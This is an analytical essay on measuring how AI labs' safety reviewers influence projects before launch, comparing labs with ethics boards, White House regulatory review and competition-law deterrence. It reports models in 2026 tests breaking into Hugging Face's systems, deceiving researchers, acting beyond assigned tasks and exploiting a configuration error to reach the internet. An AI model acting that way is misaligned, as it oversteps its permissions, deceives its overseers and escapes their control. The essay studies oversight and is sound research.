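OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows several points at which safety staff could affect a model long before anyone decides on its release. In July, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Any system that reviews only projects already thought to be dangerous can miss those whose danger is underestimated. Dual-use review had the same problem with scientists who didn't regard their own experiments as risky.

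Safety reviewers can first give advice when a team plans its research. After the breach, OpenAI required a new kind of monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The rule applies to any model at least as capable as the one OpenAI calls Sol. The monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20%, so a team with a fixed allowance could run about a sixth fewer experiments. Some teams may drop experiments that were barely worth doing, and others may work on models just below the cut-off. Dropping experiments could be over-deterrence if they were harmless and useful. A record of launch decisions would not show either response.

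Advice can also interrupt a training run. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve model isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. If OpenAI adopts this as a firm rule, its process will be much closer to a university board's review of a plan, with a written record made before the result is known.

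Advisers can also influence a review less visibly, through decisions about which dangerous tasks a model should attempt in testing, how much help it gets and how many times it may try. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. An adviser who asks for a harder test can lead the lab to conclude that a seemingly harmless model needs safeguards. But if a colleague persuades her that the test is unrealistic, the final report may not mention it.

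Reviewers can influence the safeguards too. On August 6 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. The next day it announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) and said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. By September it had also introduced a compulsory alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before more employees could use Astra. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, gives this as an example of the company's stronger safeguards in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He had a reason to present them favourably, but a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen something less disruptive than interrupting its own work.

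These steps also show how much freedom a lab has in applying its own rules. For a model at the Critical cyber threshold, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. It could reasonably reply that it hadn't established that Astra was Critical, or that the new controls met the requirement to specify safeguards. Less than two weeks later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI may well have been right that the old document was out of date, but a hospital has no comparable power to rewrite the Common Rule.

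The last chance for advice to influence a project is in setting the launch date, and the adviser may come from outside the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer. Researchers would need to rule out requests like this one before crediting a lab's own reviewers with a slow launch.

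### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour, the Associated Press reported (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (summarized in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

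Journalists described the decision differently. Beaumont calls it a delay and Gangwar a cancellation, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, says OpenAI shelved the model. OpenAI later spoke of models it had held back because it needed more time to meet its standards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If it is a corrected version of the same model, an ethics committee would record the case as a request for revision followed by approval. If OpenAI started again from an earlier stage of training, "refused" would be more accurate. Anyone counting formal decisions at labs would first need a rule for classifying such cases.

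The decision is strong evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI. The company gave up a product that Gangwar says was expected to be a major improvement, only weeks after launching the previous version. By Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, the decision probably affects other decisions too, because teams working on the next model now know that bad results in alignment tests can stop its launch.

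But we can learn very little from it about how much influence reviewers had before September. By November OpenAI had announced at least six models in the GPT-6 family, counting the one it held back. One in six is a refusal rate of 17%, four times the rate for English drug trials. With so few cases, though, the underlying rate could be anything from less than 1% to more than 60%. The count of one may also be too low, because EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company had held back "models, including GPT-6.1 Astra", without naming any others.

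The public saw OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and release its other models. It would have seen the same thing whether safety staff had persuaded researchers to redesign ten risky training runs that year and failed to foresee only Astra's problem, or nobody had listened to them until the final tests. The second possibility fits slightly better with OpenAI having finished training a model it couldn't release. However, developers can't always predict how training will change a model's behaviour, so even good early advice might not have prevented this.

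OpenAI might have stopped the launch even without a safety review. Customers don't want an agent that opens apps without permission, and a product team might have rejected the model for that reason alone. The company was also under heavy outside pressure. The Hugging Face breach had happened two months earlier, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The safety staff may still have been important, but they weren't the only people with a reason to stop the launch.

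OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out a review before each of three stages: research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. The company also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause came from monitoring, not from a vote on a proposal, and got much less attention than the cancelled launch. If such pauses are common, launch decisions are only part of what safety staff do, but OpenAI has not published how many projects its reviews have changed or how long they delayed each release.

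### What Stanford and Microsoft have counted

The best measurements of early review of AI projects come from a university. In 2020 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI began requiring researchers who wanted its grants to go through an ethics and society review. The review panel considers harm to society as well as to participants, unlike a medical ethics committee. Researchers write a short statement of their project's risks to society and what they will do about them. Professors from several disciplines read the statement and may ask for another round of review. The institute releases the money only when the process is finished.

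*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year. The panel asked ten (29%) of the 35 teams seeking the institute's smaller grants to go through another round, and three of those went through more than one. It eventually supported every project.

Even so, 15 of the 26 researchers who answered a survey (58%) said the process had influenced the design of their project. The figure was about two-thirds among those the panel had asked to do more work, and half among those it had not. The second group is more relevant to the claim about early influence, because the researchers in it who changed their designs did so without being asked. Presumably, writing the statement had made them think about the risks or about what the panel would want to read.

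This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring anticipation directly, but the evidence is thin. Half of the second group is only seven people. The people who ran the review also ran the evaluation, and their respondents hoped for more grants from the same institute. All 26 said they were willing to go through the process again, which is slightly suspicious, especially since the survey of the Columbia liaison service also contained no negative answers. "Influenced the design" could mean anything from an added sentence on data storage to a different choice of participants. With 26 answers, the true share of influenced researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

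The panel's comments most often concerned harm to minority groups, the inclusion of different kinds of people in the research, dual use, and who was represented in the data. Some of these comments call for changes that cost money, such as collecting a new data set. Checking whether the researchers made those changes would require comparing the statements with the finished studies.

Microsoft employees must report any AI project that counts as a "sensitive use", meaning it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A central team then advises them. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft counted about 900 such cases since 2019, roughly 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI, and the share was 77% in the next year's report.

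These numbers show that many Microsoft employees contact a reviewer, which the German dual-use committees could not claim, but not whether the reviews changed any products. A team that received 300 cases and changed 200 products would report the same total as one that approved all 300 without changes. The growth is also hard to interpret. Employees may have come to value the advice, or the company may have started many more projects after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. Because reporting is compulsory, the count can't show whether employees would have asked for advice voluntarily.

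Neither Stanford nor Microsoft counted the projects that people gave up before filling in the first form.

### When early review protects the company

The early influence described so far was meant to serve participants or the public, even when it was clumsy, but a company's reviewers may serve the company instead. In December 2020 Reuters described a new procedure at Google for research on "sensitive topics". Scientists were supposed to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis, or on sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google added this step to its existing check of papers for trade secrets.

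Reuters found that reviewers had asked researchers not to present Google's technology in a negative light in at least three papers. In the best-known case, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, like the one that suggests videos on YouTube. An earlier draft had raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and produce discriminatory results. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, warned that this kind of interference was becoming a serious censorship problem.

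Google declined to comment on that story, which appeared weeks after the researcher Timnit Gebru left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, said the paper had dwelt on harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. He also said Google supported research on AI ethics and was trying to improve its review of papers. In February 2021 managers promised staff a smoother and more consistent process by mid-year.

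An ordinary peer reviewer might make Dean's complaint, and a paper that leaves out known remedies does mislead its readers. But a journal's peer reviewer doesn't work for the company whose product the paper criticizes. The procedure also covered the choice of subject, so it could deter a study before there was a draft to censor. If a Google scientist decided in 2020 not to study errors in face recognition because she didn't want to spend months with the public relations team, nobody outside the company would know.

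In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children who used the company's virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta had tightened its rules on sensitive research in 2021, after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal studies. According to the documents, the company suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would keep their communications confidential, and that they describe findings in vaguer terms, avoiding words like "illegal".

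One of the four, Jason Sattizahn, said his manager had made him delete a recording of an interview in Germany. In it, a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Meta replied that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said that privacy law required it to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people, in the division that makes these products.

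Meta's point about privacy is plausible. An ethics committee might also have ordered the deletion, although it would probably have wanted the researchers to keep an anonymous note of what the boy had said. The 180 studies are a weaker defence, because approvals can't show what the lawyers removed from a study before approving it or which questions the researchers learned not to ask. The employees were complaining about both. A committee or court with access to the drafts could settle much of the dispute.

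Neither case involved a safety framework or the launch of a frontier model, so they don't show that reviewers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind behave this way now. But they do show that evidence of early influence doesn't prove a lab's review makes anyone safer. For example, a lawyer who persuades a team to write "unexpected output" instead of "deception" has changed the project early and informally, without rejecting it.

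### How a lab differs from a university board

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, whereas an American hospital's managers can't overrule a refusal by its review board. The group is more like the committee at Jülich, which advises the German laboratory's executive board. The group's advice carries weight if leadership usually follows it, and much less if employees learn that leadership doesn't.

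Reviewers and researchers at a lab also have the same employer. The lab's managers decide on reviewers' pay and promotion, and can reorganize their teams. This is partly true of university boards too, though American ones must have at least one outside member. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers one disputed example. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Working for the same company also has advantages. A safety researcher who eats lunch with the people training a model may hear about a worrying result months before it reaches a report, and can suggest a change before anyone has become attached to the plan. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which assessors from four outside organizations work on its premises, which might give them some of the same knowledge.

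A busy American medical centre may review 2,000 new studies a year, while a frontier lab launches a handful of major models. Researchers at the medical centre can therefore learn a board's habits from many small decisions. At a lab, each decision may involve a very expensive model and millions of users, and models differ enough that one decision is an uncertain guide to the next. We expect this to make employees worse at predicting formal decisions, which should lead to more refusals. But the consequences of a refusal are so serious that everyone has a strong reason to settle disagreements before the final meeting. Nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

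Deadlines make it harder for safety advisers to win those early disagreements. An academic who waits two months for an ethics committee may lose a summer, but her rivals are usually waiting for committees too. An AI lab's competitor might release something better during any delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, followed it with two more models the same month and had planned another for October. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. An adviser who wants three more weeks of tests has to persuade colleagues that the risk justifies giving up three weeks of their lead. She will find it easier to ask for a test that fits the schedule, and she may never request some of the most useful changes she has in mind.

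The people who review models at AI labs often build the safeguards too. Jain, who announced that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, runs the department responsible for making OpenAI's models safe. The nearest equivalent at a university is the biosafety officer, who helps researchers set up a laboratory and then inspects it. Researchers have a good reason to consult people in these roles early, because they know where the weak points are and can offer a fix instead of an objection. The dual role becomes difficult before a model's release, when reviewers have to judge whether a safeguard they designed, and perhaps promised to deliver by a certain date, is good enough.

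## How a lab's safety review could be assessed by its early influence

Frontier labs announce some launch decisions, but they rarely disclose how often safety advice changed or ended a project before a launch decision was made. Competition regulators and government auditors have tried to measure this kind of influence, and a lab could borrow their methods. A hypothetical year at one lab illustrates what could be measured.

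In one year, teams register 120 projects, from large training runs to small experiments on existing models. Forty teams ask a safety adviser about their plans. Twelve change their projects materially, five drop theirs and 23 carry on as before. Thirty projects reach formal review, and the reviewers refuse one.

| Outcome | Projects | Share of registered projects |
|---|---|---|
| Team asked for advice | 40 | 33% |
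| Changed materially after advice | 12 | 10% |
| Dropped after advice | 5 | 4% |
| Reached formal review | 30 | 25% |
| Refused | 1 | 1% |

The refusal rate is one in 30, or about 3%. It leaves out the 17 projects that changed or ended after advice, which are 14% of all registered projects and more than 40% of those whose teams asked for advice. The rate also varies too much by chance to compare from year to year. If the lab applied the same standards to 30 similar proposals each year, it would refuse none in more than a third of years and at least three in about one year in 13.

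But some of the 17 early changes would have happened without review. Suppose 12 of the 80 teams that never asked for advice (15%) also changed or dropped their projects, because they ran short of computing power or an early experiment failed. If the 40 teams that did ask would have changed course equally often without advice, six of the 17 changes would have happened anyway, and the other 11 can be attributed to review.

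The estimate of eleven may be too high, because people who ask for advice often already have doubts about their plans. It may also be too low, because some of the 80 teams may have made their changes to avoid trouble at formal review, so subtracting their rate may remove part of the influence the lab wants to measure. Nobody has counted the ideas that never reached the register, either. The lab would also have to count the conditions attached to its 29 approvals to tell whether early advice changed more than formal decisions did.

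### A register of early enquiries

A lab could start by keeping a record of each request for advice and what happens next. Before hearing any advice, the researcher writes down her plan and whether she means to go ahead. The adviser then adds the advice to the record. A few months later, a third person asks what became of the project and why, and assigns the reason to a category, such as the advice, a shortage of computing power or a disappointing result.

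Recording a researcher's intention before she talks to the adviser makes it possible to identify advice that saved a project. Some of the 23 teams that carried on unchanged may have been about to give up on something harmless until the adviser reassured them. A register that recorded only changes to projects would miss the effect of these conversations.

Many medical consultation services log requests, but few track outcomes, let alone the reasons for them. Research on company mergers shows how much the reasons matter. Firms that want to merge are in a similar position to researchers facing a board, because a competition authority can block a merger that would leave customers with too little choice. *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work* (2017), a literature review by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, describes a Dutch survey that asked companies what had become of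 their merger plans. They had abandoned 58% of the plans because the deal wasn't attractive enough and 5% because they expected the authority to object. Counting every abandoned plan as deterrence would have overstated the authority's influence more than twelvefold.

In an earlier Dutch study, about half of proposed deals ended shortly after the firm had talked to a competition lawyer. The researchers couldn't tell why, so they didn't count any of these deals as abandoned because of the competition authority. Among the deals that received serious attention, they found that firms abandoned 6% and amended 12% because of the authority.

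The lab could report a range to account for doubtful cases. Suppose the coders decide that advice alone explains eight of its 17 early changes, that advice combined with something else explains four, and that the other five had nothing to do with review. The lab would then report a range of 8 to 12 changes. The estimate of 11 from the comparison with other teams falls within this range, which is mildly reassuring. An estimate of two would have suggested that people were crediting the adviser out of politeness.

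Advisers could inflate these counts by requesting trivial changes and calling them important, and they have a reason to do so if the lab judges them by how many projects they change. The lab should define a material change before the year begins, for example as one that affects what a model learns to do, who can use it or how staff monitor it. The coders shouldn't work for the advisers, and they should classify some of the same cases separately to see how often they agree.

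A more serious objection is that people may stop speaking freely once they know someone is keeping a log. A researcher who wants to ask whether a half-formed idea is reckless may not want the question on file under her name. White House officials raised this objection to a very similar proposal.

### Comparing the first plan with the last

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a small White House office that reviews federal agencies' draft regulations. It can return a draft to the agency to reconsider, much as a board can refuse a study. OIRA sometimes sees drafts before the agency formally submits them, and it has said it can have the most influence at that stage. But it also held that agencies need to document only the changes made during formal review, which can be as short as one day.

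GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) examined how OIRA had changed agencies' draft rules. It covered 85 drafts from nine health, safety and environmental agencies that OIRA's database listed as changed, returned or withdrawn over one year. After checking files at OIRA and the agencies, GAO concluded that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of the 85. OIRA had suggested important changes to 17, returned seven and asked an agency to withdraw one. Counting only returned drafts would have missed 18 of these 25 cases.

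The files were often too poor for a full comparison. Agencies had clearly identified the changes between the submitted draft and the published version in only about 45% of cases, and the changes OIRA had suggested in about 62%. Most agencies had no duty to record the informal stage, so the count of 25 probably understates OIRA's effect on these drafts. It would overstate OIRA's effect on regulations in general, because GAO deliberately chose drafts that had changed or run into problems.

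It was also hard to tell whose idea a change had been. Companies and other outsiders had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 drafts, and in seven cases OIRA recommended something similar to what they wanted. For instance, steel manufacturers and a chemical company objected to listing manganese as a hazardous constituent of waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took it off the list at OIRA's suggestion. GAO couldn't determine whether the companies had influenced OIRA or OIRA had reached the same view by itself. A safety adviser at a lab might similarly pass on a product manager's request.

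One pattern in the report resembles what the selection model predicts after review suddenly becomes stricter. In the first eight months under a new head who saw OIRA as more of a gatekeeper, it returned 21 of nearly 400 drafts, or about 5%. In the next 15 months it returned two of more than 850, or about 0.2%. Agencies may have learned what the new head would accept, OIRA may have raised its objections earlier (it said informal reviews were becoming more common), or OIRA may have become less strict. The number of returned drafts is compatible with all three explanations, but good records of the informal stage could have distinguished between them.

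GAO recommended that agencies document changes made at any stage, including during informal review. OIRA warned that this could have a "chilling effect" on its discussions. GAO replied that some agencies were already disclosing such changes and that it had seen no sign of this effect there. This is useful but not decisive evidence against the objection, because the agencies that volunteered may have had the least to hide, and investigators are unlikely to hear about conversations that officials avoided. When GAO asked for better documentation again in 2009, the White House budget office generally agreed.

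The investigators accepted that officials should be able to discuss regulation in general terms without recording it. A lab could similarly let researchers discuss ideas freely with an adviser and start the log only when they ask about a specific plan. The log would miss some of the earliest influence, but trying to record every informal conversation would probably lead to fewer of them.

To use this method, the lab would save each plan when the team registers it and again when the reviewers approve it. Two readers who don't know which version came first would mark the differences and judge which version was safer. The lab should also compare the approved plan with what the team eventually did, because a team may promise monitoring and never turn it on. This comparison is easier for labs than for hospitals, since computers can record the settings of a training run automatically.

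Teams could still game the comparison. According to the CMA's review, the economist Salop has shown that companies may propose a more harmful merger if they expect the regulator to settle for a compromise. A team at a lab might likewise register a reckless first draft so that it has something to give up. If the same teams make large concessions every year, the lab should suspect that they are writing their first drafts this way.

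### Asking what people dropped

A register can't include people who never ask for advice, but confidential surveys can reach them. Competition regulators have used such surveys to estimate the deterrent effect of their enforcement. In 2007 the Office of Fair Trading, then one of Britain's competition authorities, hired the consultancy Deloitte to survey 234 senior competition lawyers and 202 companies.

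The lawyers' answers implied that companies abandoned or modified at least five mergers for each one the authorities blocked or modified. Companies reported taking outside legal advice in only a quarter of the cases where they abandoned or modified a merger over competition concerns. If lawyers saw only that quarter, the true ratio would be about 20 to one.

London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), a follow-up for the same authority, reported even higher ratios for cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers.

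| Survey | Cartels deterred per case | Other commercial agreements deterred per case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, 2007 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Companies, 2007 | 16 | 29 |
| Companies, 2011 | 28 | 40 |

The 2007 surveys of lawyers and companies differ by more than chance would explain. For cartels, the 95% confidence interval is 3.5 to 5.7 in the lawyers' survey and 9 to 24 in the companies' survey. Deloitte thought the difference came from companies that had changed their plans without consulting anyone outside. Like the lawyers, a lab's safety advisers don't see changes made without consulting them, so their records would probably understate how many projects people change because they expect an objection.

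The size of any correction depends heavily on the survey. If a quarter of the relevant changes at the invented lab followed a conversation with an adviser, its 11 early changes would imply a total of 44, but if half did, the total would be 22. A survey of a few dozen people with hazy memories couldn't establish which share was correct.

The legal scholar Veljanovski also objected that the British ratios included harmless agreements, that they might reflect the influence of other authorities, and that some respondents knew little about the law. The ratios also measured the effect of having competition law at all, not the effect of bringing one more case. The CMA found good evidence of substantial deterrence in the wider research, but no practical way to estimate how much a particular enforcement action deters.

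The ratio of early changes to refusals would be especially misleading for a lab, because the lab would look better the fewer projects it refused. With 11 early changes and one refusal, the invented lab could advertise a ratio of 11 to one. Refusing a second dangerous project would have halved the ratio, and refusing none would have left it undefined. It is safer to report the number of early changes and the number of projects they came from.

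This is also where a lab could most easily use unseen influence to excuse weak decisions. Regulators face the same temptation, since the CMA points out that a perfect merger regime would have no direct impact. But the CMA also had to deliver direct benefits to consumers of at least ten times its costs, and it couldn't count deterrence towards that target. A lab could similarly keep early influence out of its account of whether each formal decision was right.

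The lab's survey should first ask staff which projects they dropped or changed, and only then suggest reasons. It should list their own conscience, an expected refusal and the work of applying as separate answers. The wording matters because a survey can leave out the influence of review, as the 2007 survey of American life scientists did when it asked about fear of misuse but not about review boards. An outside organization should collect the answers, because in a team of five even a brief description of an abandoned project can identify the person who proposed it.

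### Sending the same plan to several reviewers

Unlike surveys and registers, test proposals can show whether reviewers would notice a dangerous project. Goldman and Katz, for example, sent flawed protocols to American university boards.

A lab could write ten test plans, some dangerous and others harmless but alarming at first sight, and give each to several reviewers separately. If the reviewers approve the dangerous plans, the lab can't credibly attribute its low refusal rate to researchers' good judgement. If the reviewers disagree, researchers have little chance of learning the standard, and cautious ones will probably avoid projects that most reviewers would allow.

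Researchers could read the same plans and predict the decisions, which would give a rough estimate of the share of refusals they foresee. If they correctly predicted 80% of refusals, the lab's one refusal would suggest that there were about five projects it would have refused, and that researchers held back the other four. If they predicted only half, it would suggest that they held back one. These estimates are very rough, because a second refusal would double them, but the lab could compare them with the five dropped projects in its register.

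Wrong predictions would be informative too, because a researcher who expects the reviewers to refuse a harmless plan might never propose it. Experienced people would make such mistakes as well as beginners, since even the experienced British ethics officers often misjudged what committees would decide.

Reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested. Hiding test plans among real ones avoids this, but reviewers who see only 30 projects a year would probably recognize an invented one, and the deception might annoy them. Lightly altered plans from earlier years would be more convincing. Even then, a test leaves out the pressure of a launch date and of a colleague who badly wants approval, so reviewers who do well on test plans might still give way in a real case.

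### Before and after a change in the rules

The best evidence that merger review deters companies comes from a 2001 rule change in the United States, where companies must notify the government before a merger above a certain size. The threshold rose from about $15 million to $50 million, so many smaller deals no longer needed notification, although they remained subject to the same antitrust law.

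*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared these newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among them but not among the larger deals. A second comparison, with mergers between companies in different industries, which are less likely to harm competition, helped rule out a general boom. Wollmann concludes that effectively all of the increase was a response to weaker scrutiny. Some companies had presumably been holding back deals that they expected the authorities to examine.

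This design avoids asking people about their motives, but it doesn't show whether the missing mergers were harmful. Stapp (2019) makes this point in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* and notes that Wollmann accepts it. Companies might have avoided harmless deals because notification was expensive or they feared a mistaken objection. Stapp also argues that the study's industry categories were far too broad to show which companies competed with each other.

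The study's sample included more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years, but the authorities blocked only about 13 a year before the change and nine a year afterwards. Stapp thinks these numbers are too small to show whether enforcement changed. If a sample that large contains too few refusals, a lab with 30 formal reviews a year can't expect to learn much from its own.

A change in the rules can also affect what people record. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, examined more than 123,000 deals and found that about 60% had no published price. After 2001, the number of such deals rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published price. Lawyers had been warning clients that announcements could attract the authorities' attention, so many companies seem to have kept quiet on purpose. *Stealth Consolidation* had left out deals without a published price and so missed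 much of the effect. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study of the same reform, finds that recorded deals shifted towards larger deals and deals within a single industry. The shift towards larger deals may be partly due to smaller ones disappearing from the records.

A lab should expect the same of its register. If projects below some level of capability no longer need a consultation, teams may start more of them, and may also describe borderline projects as below that level. Records of computing use would help, because a team can leave a detail out of a form more easily than hide a large training run.

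A lab can also introduce a rule for some teams before others, which Congress did not do. If it chooses the first group at random, differences between teams are less likely to mislead it. But with few projects, the result would still be uncertain. Suppose 60 projects come under a new consultation rule and 60 don't, and teams change or drop 15 projects in the first group and nine in the second. An increase from 15% to 25% would be important if the rule caused it, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the rule had no effect. Several labs could pool their results if they agreed on what counts as a material change. One lab could instead repeat the comparison for several years, but this would be difficult because AI labs rewrite their rules so often.

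### Counting the useful work that review stops

Each of these methods could make an intimidating board look successful. If advisers frighten a team out of a harmless experiment, the register would list a dropped project and the survey would count a case of deterrence. The lab therefore needs to count separately the good work it lost.

Competition researchers have tried to estimate how often the law deters beneficial plans. In the Dutch survey, advisers described 879 cases in which a company was unsure whether its planned conduct was legal. Companies modified their plans in 39% of these cases and abandoned them in 32%. In 106 cases (12%), the advisers thought the law had deterred an agreement that would have been good for competition. If all 106 were among the abandoned plans, the advisers thought more than a third of the abandoned plans would have been good for competition.

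Other evidence makes the problem look smaller. Deloitte asked how often British merger control discouraged beneficial mergers, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (frequently). Lawyers' answers averaged 1.80 and companies' 1.92. In *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (2023), the CMA judges the loss of such mergers to be small compared with the benefits of deterrence. The Dutch figure concerns agreements and the British one mergers, so they needn't conflict, but a count of cases is much easier to check than an average opinion.

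Safety review could deter some research that would have made a lab's models safer. Researchers may need to train a small model to deceive people so that they can test ways of detecting deception, or let a model try to switch off its monitoring in a sealed environment. On a review form, these experiments look much like the behaviour that reviewers want to prevent. A researcher may drop such an experiment rather than spend a month in meetings explaining the difference.

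The invented lab could mix its five dropped plans with ten approved ones and give them to a panel that doesn't know which are which. Suppose the panel would have approved two of the dropped plans and thought both worth doing, and one of them was a test of the lab's own monitoring. The lab should report these two as losses, even if the researchers say they were happy to take the advice. For the 12 changed projects, the panel should judge whether each became safer, less useful or both. One of the White House cases shows why the panel should ask both questions. OIRA persuaded EPA to give power stations more flexibility in limiting the environmental harm from their cooling water, which made the rule much cheaper and slightly less protective.

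The panel's judgements would be uncertain, since abandoned plans are often sketchy and the researchers who wrote them may later describe them as safer than they were. The panel would also be of little use if its members shared the advisers' habits, so most members should come from outside the company.

### Who could check the records

No lab has to keep the records described here. Existing laws concern safety frameworks and models, and would reach early advice only indirectly.

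California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a lab committed in its framework to keeping a register of early enquiries, it would be legally required to keep one until it changed the framework. The law also forbids these developers to make materially false statements about their compliance, and requires them to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

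Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Commission might therefore obtain records of the advice given on a released model, but have a much weaker claim to the file on a project that the lab abandoned.

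Outside checks of whether labs follow their frameworks are otherwise mostly voluntary. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews. They describe several ways to conduct one, and the choice would determine whether the reviewer learned anything about early influence. The minimal version relies on public documents and organization charts, which wouldn't show what an adviser told a team early in a project. A more ambitious version adds internal reports and interviews with staff, and the fullest version includes monitoring systems and code.

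The reviewers would need an unusual mix of skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms highly for experience of compliance work but low for knowledge of AI, and give organizations that test AI models the opposite ratings. They suggest the two could work together. But either might hesitate to criticize a client it hoped to keep.

A compliance review is also limited because it checks only whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention early advice, the review won't cover it, and if the framework contains only a vague promise to consult experts, almost any practice would comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors with secure access to confidential information verify a lab's claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. If a lab claimed that advice had changed 17 projects, such an auditor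 could choose some of the 17 plans and ask to see them.

Homewood and colleagues note that employees may withhold information from an auditor because they fear retaliation, are bound by confidentiality agreements or stand to make money from a successful launch. The company also has a reason to keep quiet, because a document showing that it knew about a danger and did little could help prove negligence in court. The American workplace safety agency told GAO that it kept changes made during White House review out of its official file for a similar reason. Labs might therefore avoid keeping a register unless regulators required one or a law limited how opponents could use it in court.

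The register would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it would list the most worrying ideas that a lab's researchers had decided not to pursue, with an expert's explanation of what was wrong with each. Homewood and colleagues recommend precautions from other sensitive industries, such as having reviewers read documents in a secure room and tracking which files they open. A lab could also leave the technical details out of the register and keep them with the team, so an auditor would see them only for the few projects chosen for inspection.
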